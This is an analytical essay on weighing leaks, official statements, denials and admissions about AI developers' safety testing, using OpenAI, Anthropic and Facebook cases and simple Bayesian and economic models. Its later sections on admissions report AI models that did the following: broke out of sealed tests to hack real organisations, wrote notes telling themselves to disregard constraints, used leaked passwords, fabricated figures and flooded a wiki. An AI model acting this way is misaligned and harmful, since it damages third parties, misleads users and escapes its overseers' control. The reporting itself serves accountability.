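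In practice, analysts struggle to assign the two grades independently. Baker and colleagues studied how US Army personnel used the code in 1968 and found that the grades usually matched, A with 1 and B with 2. If the number just follows the letter, it adds no information. In a 2019 review of such methods, Irwin and Mandel objected that the code's standard labels obscure subjective judgements. They recommended that analysts estimate a numerical probability that a piece of information is accurate and revise it when more evidence arrives.

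### The Washington Post on GPT-4o

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o, a model it launched that May, into one week. The tests were the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. According to the full text, reprinted in the Sun Journal, the accusations came mainly from three anonymous people who feared retaliation. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, and an anonymous representative of the preparedness team gave OpenAI's side. The evidence for the report's several claims varies a good deal.

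| Claim | OpenAI's side |
|---|---|
| The tests took one week | The team's representative confirmed it |
| Staff felt pressed to meet the launch date | The representative called the timing "squeezed", and Held called the launch stressful |
| Party invitations went out before testing began | No reply in the report |
| The process failed | Held denied cutting corners, and the representative said the week was sufficient |

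The best evidence for the first claim therefore comes from the company's own representative, who had helped plan the tests and had every reason to defend them. The claim would earn a 1 on the Admiralty scale, whatever letter the three critics deserve as sources. The last claim is much harder to grade because it is a judgement. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process". AP's rule against anonymous opinion would probably have kept that quote out of print.

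The Post did not say whether any of the three had worked on the tests. Any employee could know about a party invitation, but only someone close to the testing could judge whether a week was enough. The representative gave a more detailed account, saying that in April he had raised the tight schedule with senior leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, and that they had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. He said his team had rehearsed the tests, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to study the results. Internal records could confirm or refute nearly all of this. If this is true, it partly explains how the tests could fit into a week, but it also means that the reviewers had to hurry.

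The named critics support the view that OpenAI hurried in general, but neither witnessed that week's tests of GPT-4o. William Saunders, a former research engineer who had described a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, had resigned in February, before the tests. Jan Leike, who resigned days after the launch and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", had led a different team. The Post quoted no outside tester, and many of the dismayed employees had expected the model to pass, so the report is evidence of a hurried process and not of a dangerous model.

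### The Financial Times on days instead of months

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate new models. One summary of the report, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), describes its sources as eight people "familiar with the matter". A second, *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), is more helpful because it identifies them as OpenAI staff or third-party testers. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless".

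Many outlets repeated the story within days, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Every version traced back to the same eight people, although a reader who saw the story in five places might have become more confident in it each time.

OpenAI did not deny the shorter testing times in its published replies, which included Johannes Heidecke's remark about automation. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the newly updated Preparedness Framework. That policy covers how the company intends to test its models, so it cannot show how long testers had with earlier ones.

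The eight people were well placed to say how long they had for testing, but not necessarily whether OpenAI's testing as a whole had become less thorough. Outside testers know when their access to a model began and ended, but they usually don't know which tests OpenAI's own staff ran in the meantime or how much of the work was automated. Even staff may not know. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that "I could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it". The comparison with GPT-4 also needs care, because a model that builds on an already tested one may need fewer new tests.

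The 2024 report makes the 2025 one easier to believe, since OpenAI's own representative had already confirmed a week of testing for one major model. It also makes the 2025 report more awkward for the company, because Held had said in 2024 that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future, and a tester who got only days did not get that extra time.

Soon after the Financial Times story, METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, published its evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model. It wrote that it had done the work in a relatively short time, using only simple tools to help the model perform tasks. METR was speaking under its own name and from firsthand knowledge. Its statement supports the Financial Times story for one tester and one model, but does not show how thoroughly OpenAI tested o3 itself.

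## How can a genuine leaked document mislead?

An authentic, accurate leaked document can still mislead readers because someone chose it from among many others. *Filtered Evidence*, an entry on the reasoning forum LessWrong, defines filtered evidence as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. An engineer's message about an unfinished test is filtered evidence if the leaker searched for messages that would embarrass the company. The message's weight then depends on both what the engineer wrote and how the leaker searched.

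### Why the method of selection matters

The best-known illustration is the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle named after a game-show host. A contestant chooses one of three doors, one of which hides $100,000. The contestant picks door 1, the host opens door 2 to reveal an empty room, and the contestant may then switch to door 3. Yudkowsky explains in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) that whether the contestant should switch depends on the host's rule for opening doors.

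| Host's rule | Chance that the money is behind door 3 |
|---|---|
| Always opens an empty door that the contestant did not pick | 2/3 |
| Always opens door 2, whatever is behind it | 1/2 |
| Opens a door only if the contestant has picked the money | 0 |

The contestant sees the same empty room in all three cases. A host who always opens an empty door can do so wherever the money is, so door 1 keeps its original 1/3 chance and door 3 has the other 2/3. A host who always opens door 2 might have revealed the money. Because he didn't, doors 1 and 3 are equally likely.

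In *Conditional Probability* (1985), the statistician Glenn Shafer argued that the usual formula for updating a probability works only when people know in advance what they might learn and under what circumstances, a set of rules he called a protocol. In one of his examples, a dealer takes two cards from a pack of four that contains two aces, then announces that she has the ace of spades. If someone had asked her about that card, the chance that she has both aces is 1/3, because three of the six possible hands contain the ace of spades and one of those three holds both aces. But if she had planned to name any ace she held, choosing at random if she held both, the chance is only 1/5, because a dealer with both aces would have named the other one half the time.

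The same true report can support opposite conclusions, depending on how the speaker chose what to report. In an example from Yudkowsky, a coin is equally likely to be biased two-thirds towards heads or two-thirds towards tails. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, each head doubles the odds of a bias towards heads, which become 8 to 1 in favour. If the speaker reports every head, the other seven flips must have been tails. Each tail halves the odds, so they become 2³ to 2⁷, or 16 to 1 against a bias towards heads.

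### One damning document out of 5,000

Suppose that an AI developer has 5,000 internal documents about its safety tests. If its practice is sound, each document has a 0.001 chance of looking damning, and if its practice is careless, a 0.01 chance. These figures are invented. A reporter who draws one document at random and finds it damning has fairly strong evidence of carelessness:

likelihood ratio = 0.01 / 0.001 = 10

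A leaker who reads all 5,000 and hands over one damning document supplies almost none. What matters in that case is how likely each kind of company is to have at least one such document:

sound company: 1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 0.993

careless company: 1 − 0.99^5000 ≈ 1

likelihood ratio ≈ 1 / 0.993 ≈ 1.007

A sound company would have at least one damning document 99.3% of the time, so the leaker could nearly always find one. The reporter could be holding the same document in both cases.

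Twenty damning documents are again strong evidence of carelessness. On average, a sound company has 5 of them and a careless company has 50. The leaker would almost certainly find twenty at a careless company, but only about one sound company in 3 million would have that many, so the likelihood ratio is about 3 million.

That enormous figure applies only if the leaker stopped at twenty damning documents but had more. If the leaker handed over all twenty that existed, the ratio is only about 2.7, because twenty is far too many for a sound company but also far too few for a careless one. Yudkowsky argues similarly, in a discussion below his essay, that listeners should grow more confident while a one-sided advocate keeps producing good arguments, and much less confident when the advocate stops, because stopping shows that there are no more. Readers of a leak rarely know whether there are more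 damning documents, because leakers hold some back to avoid being identified and reporters run out of space.

The figure of 3 million is also correct only if one damning document does not make another more likely. Real documents cluster, because a single bad week can produce a dozen anxious messages. Suppose every incident generates ten damning documents. A sound company then has 0.5 incidents on average and a careless one has 5, and the twenty documents represent only two incidents. A sound company would have at least two incidents about 9% of the time and a careless company about 96% of the time, so the ratio falls to about 11.

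A reader who began with a 10% suspicion of carelessness would end in very different places:

| What the reader learns | Probability that the company is careless |
|---|---|
| A document drawn at random is damning | 53% |
| A leaker searched all 5,000 and found a damning one | 10.1% |
| A leaker found twenty, and there are no others | 23% |
| A leaker found twenty, from two incidents | 54% |
| A leaker found twenty independent ones and could have found more | Over 99.99% |

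Nobody could be as confident as the last row suggests, because nobody has measured how many damning-looking documents a sound AI developer produces. If the rate were 0.004 instead of 0.001, a sound company would have twenty such documents on average, and the ratio for twenty independent documents would drop from 3 million to about 1.9. The rate may well be high at companies that take safety seriously, since they pay people to look for problems and write them down.

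Reporters can make a leak much more informative by stating how many documents they received, how they searched them and how many separate incidents the worst ones describe. If they have the whole collection, they can also choose a month or a project in advance and report everything in it, including the routine documents.

### What leakers want

A leaker's motive helps readers guess what the leaker left out. In *The Government/Press Connection* (1984), the political scientist Stephen Hess sorted Washington leaks by motive, including advancing or blocking a policy, settling a grudge, winning a reporter's goodwill and exposing wrongdoing. All of these motives could arise at an AI developer, where an employee may want a release delayed, a manager may have lost an argument about computing power, or a departing executive may be about to found a competitor.

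A sincere whistleblower and a vengeful colleague both look for the worst documents and may choose the same ones, so a good motive does not make the selection representative. Motive matters more to whether a leaker would alter the documents. Someone who expects to testify about them has a reason not to cut a paragraph that changes their meaning, while an anonymous rival may have no such reason.

The person who wrote a document and the person who leaked it may have different motives, so it also helps to consider them separately. A leaker with a grievance may release only one page of a test engineer's even-handed summary of a model's results. An impartial leaker may pass on a memo that someone wrote to get a colleague fired.

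Suspicion of leakers can go too far. Yudkowsky warns against using the idea of filtering to dismiss any unwelcome evidence. A reader who knows a dispute well has probably heard the company's best arguments, and has no reason to imagine that the leaker concealed better ones. The danger of being misled by a selective leak is greatest for someone who is new to the subject and has heard only one side. Courts address this problem by giving both sides a motive to produce evidence. A company can similarly publish the documents that a leaker omitted, although it will also be selective.

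### Drafts, old policies and missing context

Even without a hostile leaker, an internal document can mislead because its author wrote it for colleagues who knew things that outsiders don't.

A draft may contain a proposal that the company later rejected. An approved policy may have lapsed before the events in dispute, so a testing manual from 2024 could be authentic but irrelevant to a release in 2026. A reporter needs to find out who approved a document and when it was in force before using it as evidence of what the company did.

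Many internal documents also argue for one faction's view. A safety team that wants more staff has a reason to make gaps in testing sound serious, and a product team that wants to launch has a reason to make them sound minor. Readers will take whichever memo leaks first as the company's private opinion of itself, even if the company had no single opinion.

Missing context can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A note that a model "failed" a biological weapons test might alarm an outsider, but it may mean the model failed to give useful help, which is reassuring. Statistics are especially easy to misread, because a slide written for specialists may omit which people its percentages describe.

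### Facebook's slides on teenage girls

A percentage of this kind started a long dispute in September 2021, when the Wall Street Journal reported on Facebook's internal research into how its app Instagram affected teenagers. A slide from 2019 contained the line "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied it along with tens of thousands of other pages. Facebook objected to how people were reading the slides but did not claim they were forged.

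The "one in three" referred to girls who had told researchers they had body image issues, not to all teenage girls. The Journal's article mentioned this, but the slide's headline did not, and the headline was repeated more widely. If, hypothetically, 40% of girls reported such issues, about 13% of all girls would have said Instagram made those issues worse.

A statistic about suicide had the same problem. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram. Facebook replied that this group made up about 1% of everyone surveyed. Both descriptions are accurate, and 1% of a very large number of users is still a lot of teenagers.

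Pratiti Raychoudhury, Facebook's head of research, raised two more objections in a public reply. She said that some of the research drew on only 40 teenagers. She also said that for 11 of the 12 problems on the slide, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who struggled with the problem more often said Instagram made it better than worse. Shortly before a Senate hearing, the company published two of the slide presentations with annotations, where it noted among other things that the methods could not show whether Instagram caused any of these problems.

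That last objection is sound, because the researchers had asked teenagers how they thought Instagram affected them, and people can be wrong about what causes their moods. The figure of 40 was less fair, because the company was using it to correct one selective number with another. It described only the small-scale part of a project that also surveyed about 2,500 teenagers in Britain and the United States. The company had also chosen which presentations to annotate, and the Journal responded by publishing six of the documents itself.

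The slides are weak evidence of how much harm Instagram did, but much better evidence that Facebook's own researchers had bluntly told colleagues about a possible harm, even if their estimate was wrong. Leaked test results from an AI developer could similarly show what staff reported to their managers, even if the test was poor.

### The New Yorker's investigation of Sam Altman

In April 2026 The New Yorker published *Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?*, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. The article examines whether OpenAI's chief executive is honest, and looks closely at the board's November 2023 decision to fire him, which it reversed within days. The reporters used about 70 pages of memos that Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, had compiled for the board. They also had more than 200 pages of material related to Dario Amodei, a former senior colleague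 who now runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors.

Nobody assembled this material to give a balanced picture. Sutskever had begun to rally the board against Altman, as Marantz recounts in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, and had no reason to include times when Altman had been candid. Tech Brew describes Amodei's pages as notes he took while working at OpenAI, so he wrote them before he had a rival company to promote. But he and Altman were already in conflict, and Amodei's company now stands to gain if customers and recruits distrust OpenAI.

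A single damning page from such files would mean very little, and Farrow and Marantz do not rely on one. They told WNYC Studios that the memos contain no "smoking gun" and that the case rests on many smaller incidents. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their article's description of these as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". The incidents range from a boast about table tennis, which Altman said was probably a joke, to an allegation that he misled board members and executives about a product's safety testing requirements.

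This argument relies on twenty documents instead of one, but it has the same two weaknesses. One is that the incidents may not be independent. In *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever confirmed that his memo included screenshots and said that most of his screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati later testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony carries more weight because it was under oath, but it is not a second source for incidents that Sutskever learned about from her.

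The other weakness is that nobody knows how large a file a determined colleague could compile on an ordinary chief executive. In The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*, Farrow answers that Altman stands out even in an industry that tolerates founders who promise different things to different people. This is an experienced reporter's judgement and probably the best comparison available, but Farrow has not investigated other chief executives for 18 months, as he did Altman.

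Discarded ideas can also be hard to interpret. The reporters describe a plan OpenAI's leaders once discussed to sell the company's future technology to the highest bidder among competing governments, including those of China and Russia. Some employees threatened to quit over it. OpenAI says the plan was only one of many ideas under consideration, and the company never carried it out. The episode is good evidence that leaders were willing to discuss such a plan, but not that they would have gone through with it.

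Altman accepted some of the criticism. He told the reporters that his tendency to please people and avoid conflict had caused problems earlier in his career, and that he had at least partly moved past it. Days after publication, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at his home, he wrote a blog post calling the article "incendiary". In the same post, quoted in TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*, he wrote that he was "not proud of being conflict-averse" and that he had handled the conflict with the old board badly.

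These replies make it more believable that colleagues received contradictory assurances from Altman, but they don't establish whether he meant to deceive anyone, and the memos can't easily settle that either. A man who tells two people what each wants to hear may leave the same messages whether he is lying or avoiding an argument. Farrow finds conflict avoidance a plausible explanation, and told WNYC Studios that he did not come away thinking of Altman as a villain.

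Farrow and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, which does a good deal to correct for the one-sidedness of the files. They spoke to Altman's defenders as well as his critics, and to investors who had helped bring him back. They also spoke to Altman repeatedly, and Farrow says that he left out some material when Altman's objections persuaded him. Most of the people they interviewed said they could not rely on what Altman told them. That is much broader support than two former colleagues' files could provide, though people with a complaint may be more willing than others to talk to an investigative reporter.

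The number of interviews is weaker evidence if many of the sources were repeating one another, as happened in one part of the investigation. Farrow heard lurid claims about Altman's private life from people across the industry, many of whom treated them as common knowledge. He spent months on the claims and found no evidence for them. Altman's rivals were promoting them, he said, and some of the material came from intermediaries whom Musk had paid. Musk declined to be interviewed. If so many well-placed people could repeat unsupported claims, a general reputation for dishonesty should also count for less than first-hand accounts of particular conversations. But the reporters refused to print the claims as fact, which is a reason to trust their selection of the rest.

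An independent review could have collected the evidence that Sutskever and Amodei had no reason to keep. After Altman's return, the law firm WilmerHale investigated the firing, as departing board members had demanded. But Farrow told The Verge that the firm delivered its findings only in oral briefings, and OpenAI published an 800-word press release describing a breakdown in trust. Altman said he believed that everyone who later joined the board had received a briefing, while a person with direct knowledge told the reporters that this was a lie. Farrow acknowledged that Altman might have been misinformed.

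## How much is a developer's official statement worth?

Companies choose what to publish just as leakers do, and press officers and lawyers help them with the wording. An official statement is good evidence mainly to the extent that the company would risk harm by making a false one. That risk depends on how likely someone is to expose the falsehood and on what would follow, such as a fine or the loss of customers' trust.

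In the example of the engineer's message, one reader ended up 40% sure that the company had released its model with a promised test unfinished. Suppose the company now replies that it finished every test, and that 90% of companies that really had finished would say so. If lying is free, 90% of those that hadn't finished would say the same, and the reader stays at 40%. If lying is risky enough that only 30% of them would do it, the reply counts for something:

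new odds = (40/60) × (30/90) = 2/9, which is a probability of about 18%.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and nobody can check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information such talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

Suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards could be anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and only the developer knows it. A regulator wants an accurate estimate, but the developer wants the estimate to be 10 points too high. If the regulator believed exact scores, every developer would add 10 points, so the regulator can't trust exact scores. The developer can still be honest in a cruder message. Suppose the regulator takes "weak" to mean 0 to 30 and estimates 15, and takes "strong" to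 mean 30 to 100 and estimates 65. A developer at 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. Developers below 30 do better by saying "weak", and those above 30 do better by saying "strong".

In this example, *N* different messages can be credible only if

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 100,

where *b* is the number of points by which the developer wants the estimate to exceed the truth. With *b* at 10, two messages work (40 is less than 100) but three do not (120 is more). Once *b* reaches 25, even two messages fail and the talk conveys nothing.

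A company that only wants to look as safe as possible has a very large *b*, so a sentence such as "safety is our top priority" is worth almost nothing. Sometimes the interests of a company and its audience are closer. A developer that sells a model to hospitals, for example, may want them to know the model's weaknesses, because it would share the blame for an accident.

### When silence is bad news

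A company's silence can be informative if the company could have proved a favourable claim, for instance with test results confirmed by an outside laboratory. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981, using an argument economists call unravelling, that almost every company would publish in that situation even if no law required it.

Imagine five equally common kinds of company, whose safeguards block 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of attempts to misuse a model. Each company knows its own figure and can publish proof of it for free. Readers assume that a silent company's figure is the average for all the companies that are still silent.

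| Companies still silent | Estimate for a silent company | Companies that gain by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 40, 60, 80, 100 | 60% | 80 and 100 |
| 20, 40, 60 | 40% | 60 |
| 20, 40 | 30% | 40 |
| 20 | 20% | None |

The best companies publish because readers would otherwise assume they are average. This lowers the average quality of the companies that stay silent, which gives the next-best company a reason to publish too. Eventually only the worst company is silent, so readers should assume that any silent company is the worst.

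This conclusion depends on readers knowing that the company has the figure. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), the accounting researcher Ronald Dye showed what happens when they don't. Suppose that half the companies of each kind never ran the test, and that outsiders can't tell which ones. Companies that measured 60% or more still publish, but those that measured 20% or 40% can now hide among the untested. Out of every 100 companies, 50 are untested, with an average of 60%, and 20 are hiding a bad result:

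estimate for a silent company = (50 × 60 + 10 × 20 + 10 × 40) / 70 ≈ 51%.

Outsiders seldom know which tests an AI developer has run, so a company that knows its safeguards block only 20% of attacks can usually pass for one whose safeguards block about half.

Unravelling can also stop early if publishing harms the company, for example because test details would help attackers or competitors. Suppose every company has run the test, but publishing does as much harm as losing 25 points of reputation. The companies at 100% and 80% still gain by publishing, which lowers the estimate for the silent ones to 40%. Publishing would leave the company at 60% with the equivalent of 35%, so it stays silent. Silence is still a mildly bad sign, but it no longer identifies the worst company.

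People also have to infer bad news from silence, and many don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in a laboratory game. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either showed it to a receiver or stayed silent, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for an accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a high one. If unravelling were complete, only senders with a 1 would gain nothing by showing it, so receivers would guess 1 whenever the sender stayed silent.

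Instead, senders showed good numbers and hid bad ones, and many receivers guessed too high when a number was withheld. If senders hid every 1 and 2, for example, the average hidden number would be 1.5, and a receiver who guessed 3 would be guessing twice that. Senders' beliefs about receivers' reactions were accurate on average, so hiding a low number often made sense.

The receivers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. People who judge AI developers get very little feedback, because the records that would reveal their mistakes stay private. They also face a harder problem than the receivers, who knew that every sender had a number to show. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure argued that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means.

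### How to read a denial

Most disputed statements fall somewhere between a provable claim and complete silence. The company has replied, and the reader has to work out what the reply rules out. For example, a company could give any of the following five replies to a report that it released a model before finishing its biology tests.

| Reply | Kind | What it would rule out |
|---|---|---|
| "All 12 biology tests ended on 3 March, two days before release." | Specific denial | The reported failure |
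| "We take safety extremely seriously." | General reassurance | Nothing |
| "We have never released an untested model." | Denial of a claim nobody made | A release with no tests at all |
| "The version in our app passed every required test." | True only of one product | A failure in the app, but not in the version sold to businesses |
| "No required tests are outstanding." | True only of one period | A gap today, but not on the release date |

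A specific denial is worth the most because it is the easiest to disprove. A test log or a single engineer could show that the tests ended on 6 March, and the company would then have to explain both the late test and the lie. Companies sometimes have to withdraw specific denials, so even these are far from proof.

A reader can check a company's denial by writing down the allegation, negating it, and comparing the result with the company's statement. Any difference in wording may matter. For example, "The story contains inaccuracies" is true if the reporter got one job title wrong, and "We followed our process" is true if the process allowed an exception.

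Dario Amodei's reply to an Axios article in November 2026 is a useful test of this method. He wrote that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest otherwise. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026), he did not address his earlier remarks. In a New York Times interview that February, he had said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. In late 2024, he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders and order humans around.

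Amodei's denial is clear, but it covers only the most extreme position. A person could want AI to make some life-or-death decisions without wanting humanity to give up its free will, and the 2024 remark was a prediction, which is weak evidence of what he wanted. So the denial could be true despite his earlier remarks, which it does not withdraw. A document also could not easily disprove the denial, because it is about his own beliefs.

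A vague reply is only weak evidence of guilt. The press officer may have had an hour to answer and no access to the test logs, or a lawyer may have cut every factual sentence because of a pending lawsuit. It is stronger evidence if the company has had weeks to check a simple fact and still answers a different question.

### The WilmerHale summary

WilmerHale began its review of the Altman firing in December 2023, so OpenAI had three months to prepare the summary it published in March 2024. OpenAI stated there that the lawyers had examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, which shows how hard they worked but not what they found.

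The summary also contains some real information. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion in firing Altman, had not made a full inquiry or let him respond to its concerns, and had lost trust in him. The firm also found that the board had not acted out of worry about product safety or security, how fast OpenAI was developing its models, its finances, or what it had told investors, customers or business partners.

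That list is long and specific, but it leaves out the old board's complaint, made in its post of 17 November 2023, that Altman had not been consistently candid with the board. There had been plenty of speculation about a safety dispute, so OpenAI was answering a question that people had asked. But a reader could easily take the list to mean that the lawyers had cleared Altman of dishonesty.

Elsewhere in the summary, OpenAI reported WilmerHale's conclusion that the board's post "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This confirms that the directors fired Altman for the reason they gave, but not that they were right about him. The finding that his conduct "did not mandate removal" doesn't settle whether they were right either, since a board can decide that a chief executive misled it and still keep him.

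Neither Dye's argument nor the risks of disclosure can fully explain this gap. After reading 30,000 documents and interviewing directors, the lawyers must have had a good deal of evidence on whether Altman had misled the board. Publishing all of it could have exposed witnesses and forfeited the protection for lawyers' advice, but adding one sentence on that question would have exposed nobody. If WilmerHale had found that Altman was honest with the board, OpenAI would have had strong reason to say so. OpenAI published no such finding, which is moderate evidence that the lawyers didn't make one. They may have concluded that he misled the board, or avoided the question because the board only needed to know whether it could keep him.

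News accounts at the time implied that a full written report existed. OODA Loop (2024) wrote that the lawyers had "submitted their report", and according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*, OpenAI did not release the full version. OpenAI's announcement mentions a review, findings and briefings, but never a written report. If Ronan Farrow is right that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings, reporters mistook a decision not to write a report for a decision not to publish one. No later account seems to have established that a full written report exists.

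Lawyers often give oral briefings to protect confidential advice, so the choice does not prove that anyone wanted to hide the findings. But it makes the summary harder to check, because there is no written report for an employee to leak. Readers have to rely on a committee of the board that had already chosen to bring Altman back.

### Admissions against interest

An admission against interest is a statement that harms the person or company making it. It deserves more trust than a reassurance because companies have little reason to invent their own failures. Two disclosures from 2026 show how much more trust it deserves.

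On 30 July, Anthropic announced that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, reported that the company had found the incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. Anthropic had told the models to find a piece of secret information in a fictional network. The test environments should have been sealed off from the internet, but the models attacked real organisations instead. The earliest incidents dated from April.

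Two of the three organisations said they had not noticed the incidents, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. Anthropic could therefore probably have kept the incidents quiet, which makes its admission especially good evidence that they happened. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That disclosure is weaker evidence of candour, because Hugging Face already knew about the attack and could have announced it.

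The parts of an admission that excuse the company deserve no extra trust. Anthropic said that its models had used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, which makes the models sound less dangerous and the victims sound careless. That may well be accurate, but a company would be glad to say it even if it weren't. Timing can also make an admission less damaging. Anthropic made its admission days after a competitor had admitted to something similar, when it could expect to look careful for having searched for such incidents.

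An admission can also defend a developer against a worse accusation. OpenAI has said that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. This is embarrassing because OpenAI had promised close monitoring, but it also implies that nobody at the company knowingly let the attack continue.

The second disclosure came from OpenAI on 16 September. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explained how the company would report models that act against their developers' intentions, and OpenAI published six reports covering the previous six months. In one case, a model in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries it kept of its own work, some of which told it to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking for company earnings figures searched public code for leaked passwords to online services and used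 one. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made some up. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six cases involved unreleased research models or training runs.

Outsiders could hardly have discovered these cases, so the six reports are good evidence that the events took place. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI is generally open. Less than two weeks earlier, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective had revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, and promised a reporting framework. In a post quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time" to define when and how it shared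 such incidents.

The lack of a standard plausibly explains some of the earlier silence, since a company that sees odd behaviour every day has to choose what to report. But OpenAI wrote this after outsiders had exposed the wiki episode, when admitting it did the company little harm.

### What silence means after an admission

Admitting some faults can make a company's silence about others more or less reassuring, depending on what share of its faults it normally admits. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer had another serious incident. If the developer publishes 80% of its serious incidents, its silence should lower the reader's estimate to about 17% (0.2/1.2). If it publishes only 10%, the estimate should fall only to about 47% (0.9/1.9).

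The number of published faults does not reveal that share, because six reports could be all of the serious cases or a small fraction of them. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, alleges that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean that OpenAI published six cases out of 80, because a loss of control may not be the same thing as the misbehaviour covered by the September framework, and the two counts may cover different periods. But if the state has quoted OpenAI correctly, the company knew of many more incidents of some kind than the public did.

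The same complaint alleges that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about, in a dispute over a subpoena the state served in September. This is one side's account, but it is relevant to how readers should treat the six reports, because a company that has counted its incidents can no longer explain its silence by saying it has no evidence.

Readers can draw a firmer but narrower conclusion from what Anthropic's disclosure does not mention. The company said it had searched a specific collection of 141,000 runs for signs that models had reached the internet from sealed tests. Readers can be somewhat confident that it did not find and omit a fourth intrusion in that collection, since it had already admitted to three and a fourth would have added little embarrassment. They can infer much less about training runs or ordinary internal use, which the announced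 search did not cover.

A reporting rule published in advance also helps outsiders interpret a developer's silence, just as a contestant in the Monty Hall problem needs to know the host's rule to interpret which door he opens. Before September, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI's silence about a kind of incident meant that none had occurred or that nobody had thought to publish one. If OpenAI now follows its framework, silence about a kind of incident that clearly meets the criteria will be evidence that none occurred. Someone outside the company would have to check a sample of the unpublished cases before readers could rely on this.

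### Which false statements are illegal

Legal penalties raise the cost of a false statement, but only for some kinds of statement.

| Statement | Main US law | Possible cost if false or misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Claims about catastrophic risk or following a safety framework | California's SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Safety claims that mislead the public or customers | State consumer-protection laws | Civil penalties and court orders |
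| The document offering shares to the public | Section 11 of the Securities Act | Investors' losses, even without intent to deceive |
| Other specific claims important to investors | Rule 10b-5 | Investors' losses and regulators' penalties, if the company knew or was reckless |
| Vague reassurance | Usually none | Very little |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the law that addresses this problem most directly. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The ban appears to cover even a press officer's claim that the company tested a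 model in line with its framework, because it is not limited to formal filings.

The ban has large gaps. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A false statement about a smaller danger may fall outside the law unless it also concerns the framework. The ban also exempts any statement the company made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

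Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalties, according to the full text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so it is a weak deterrent. An investigation that exposes internal emails would probably worry a company more.

SB 53 also makes some silences easier to interpret. Large developers that release a new frontier model must publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, which they can do in a system card. If they redact a required document, they must generally describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. A reader who sees a redaction therefore knows that the evidence exists, which removes the uncertainty in Dye's argument. However, the law accepts trade secrets and security as valid reasons for hiding it.

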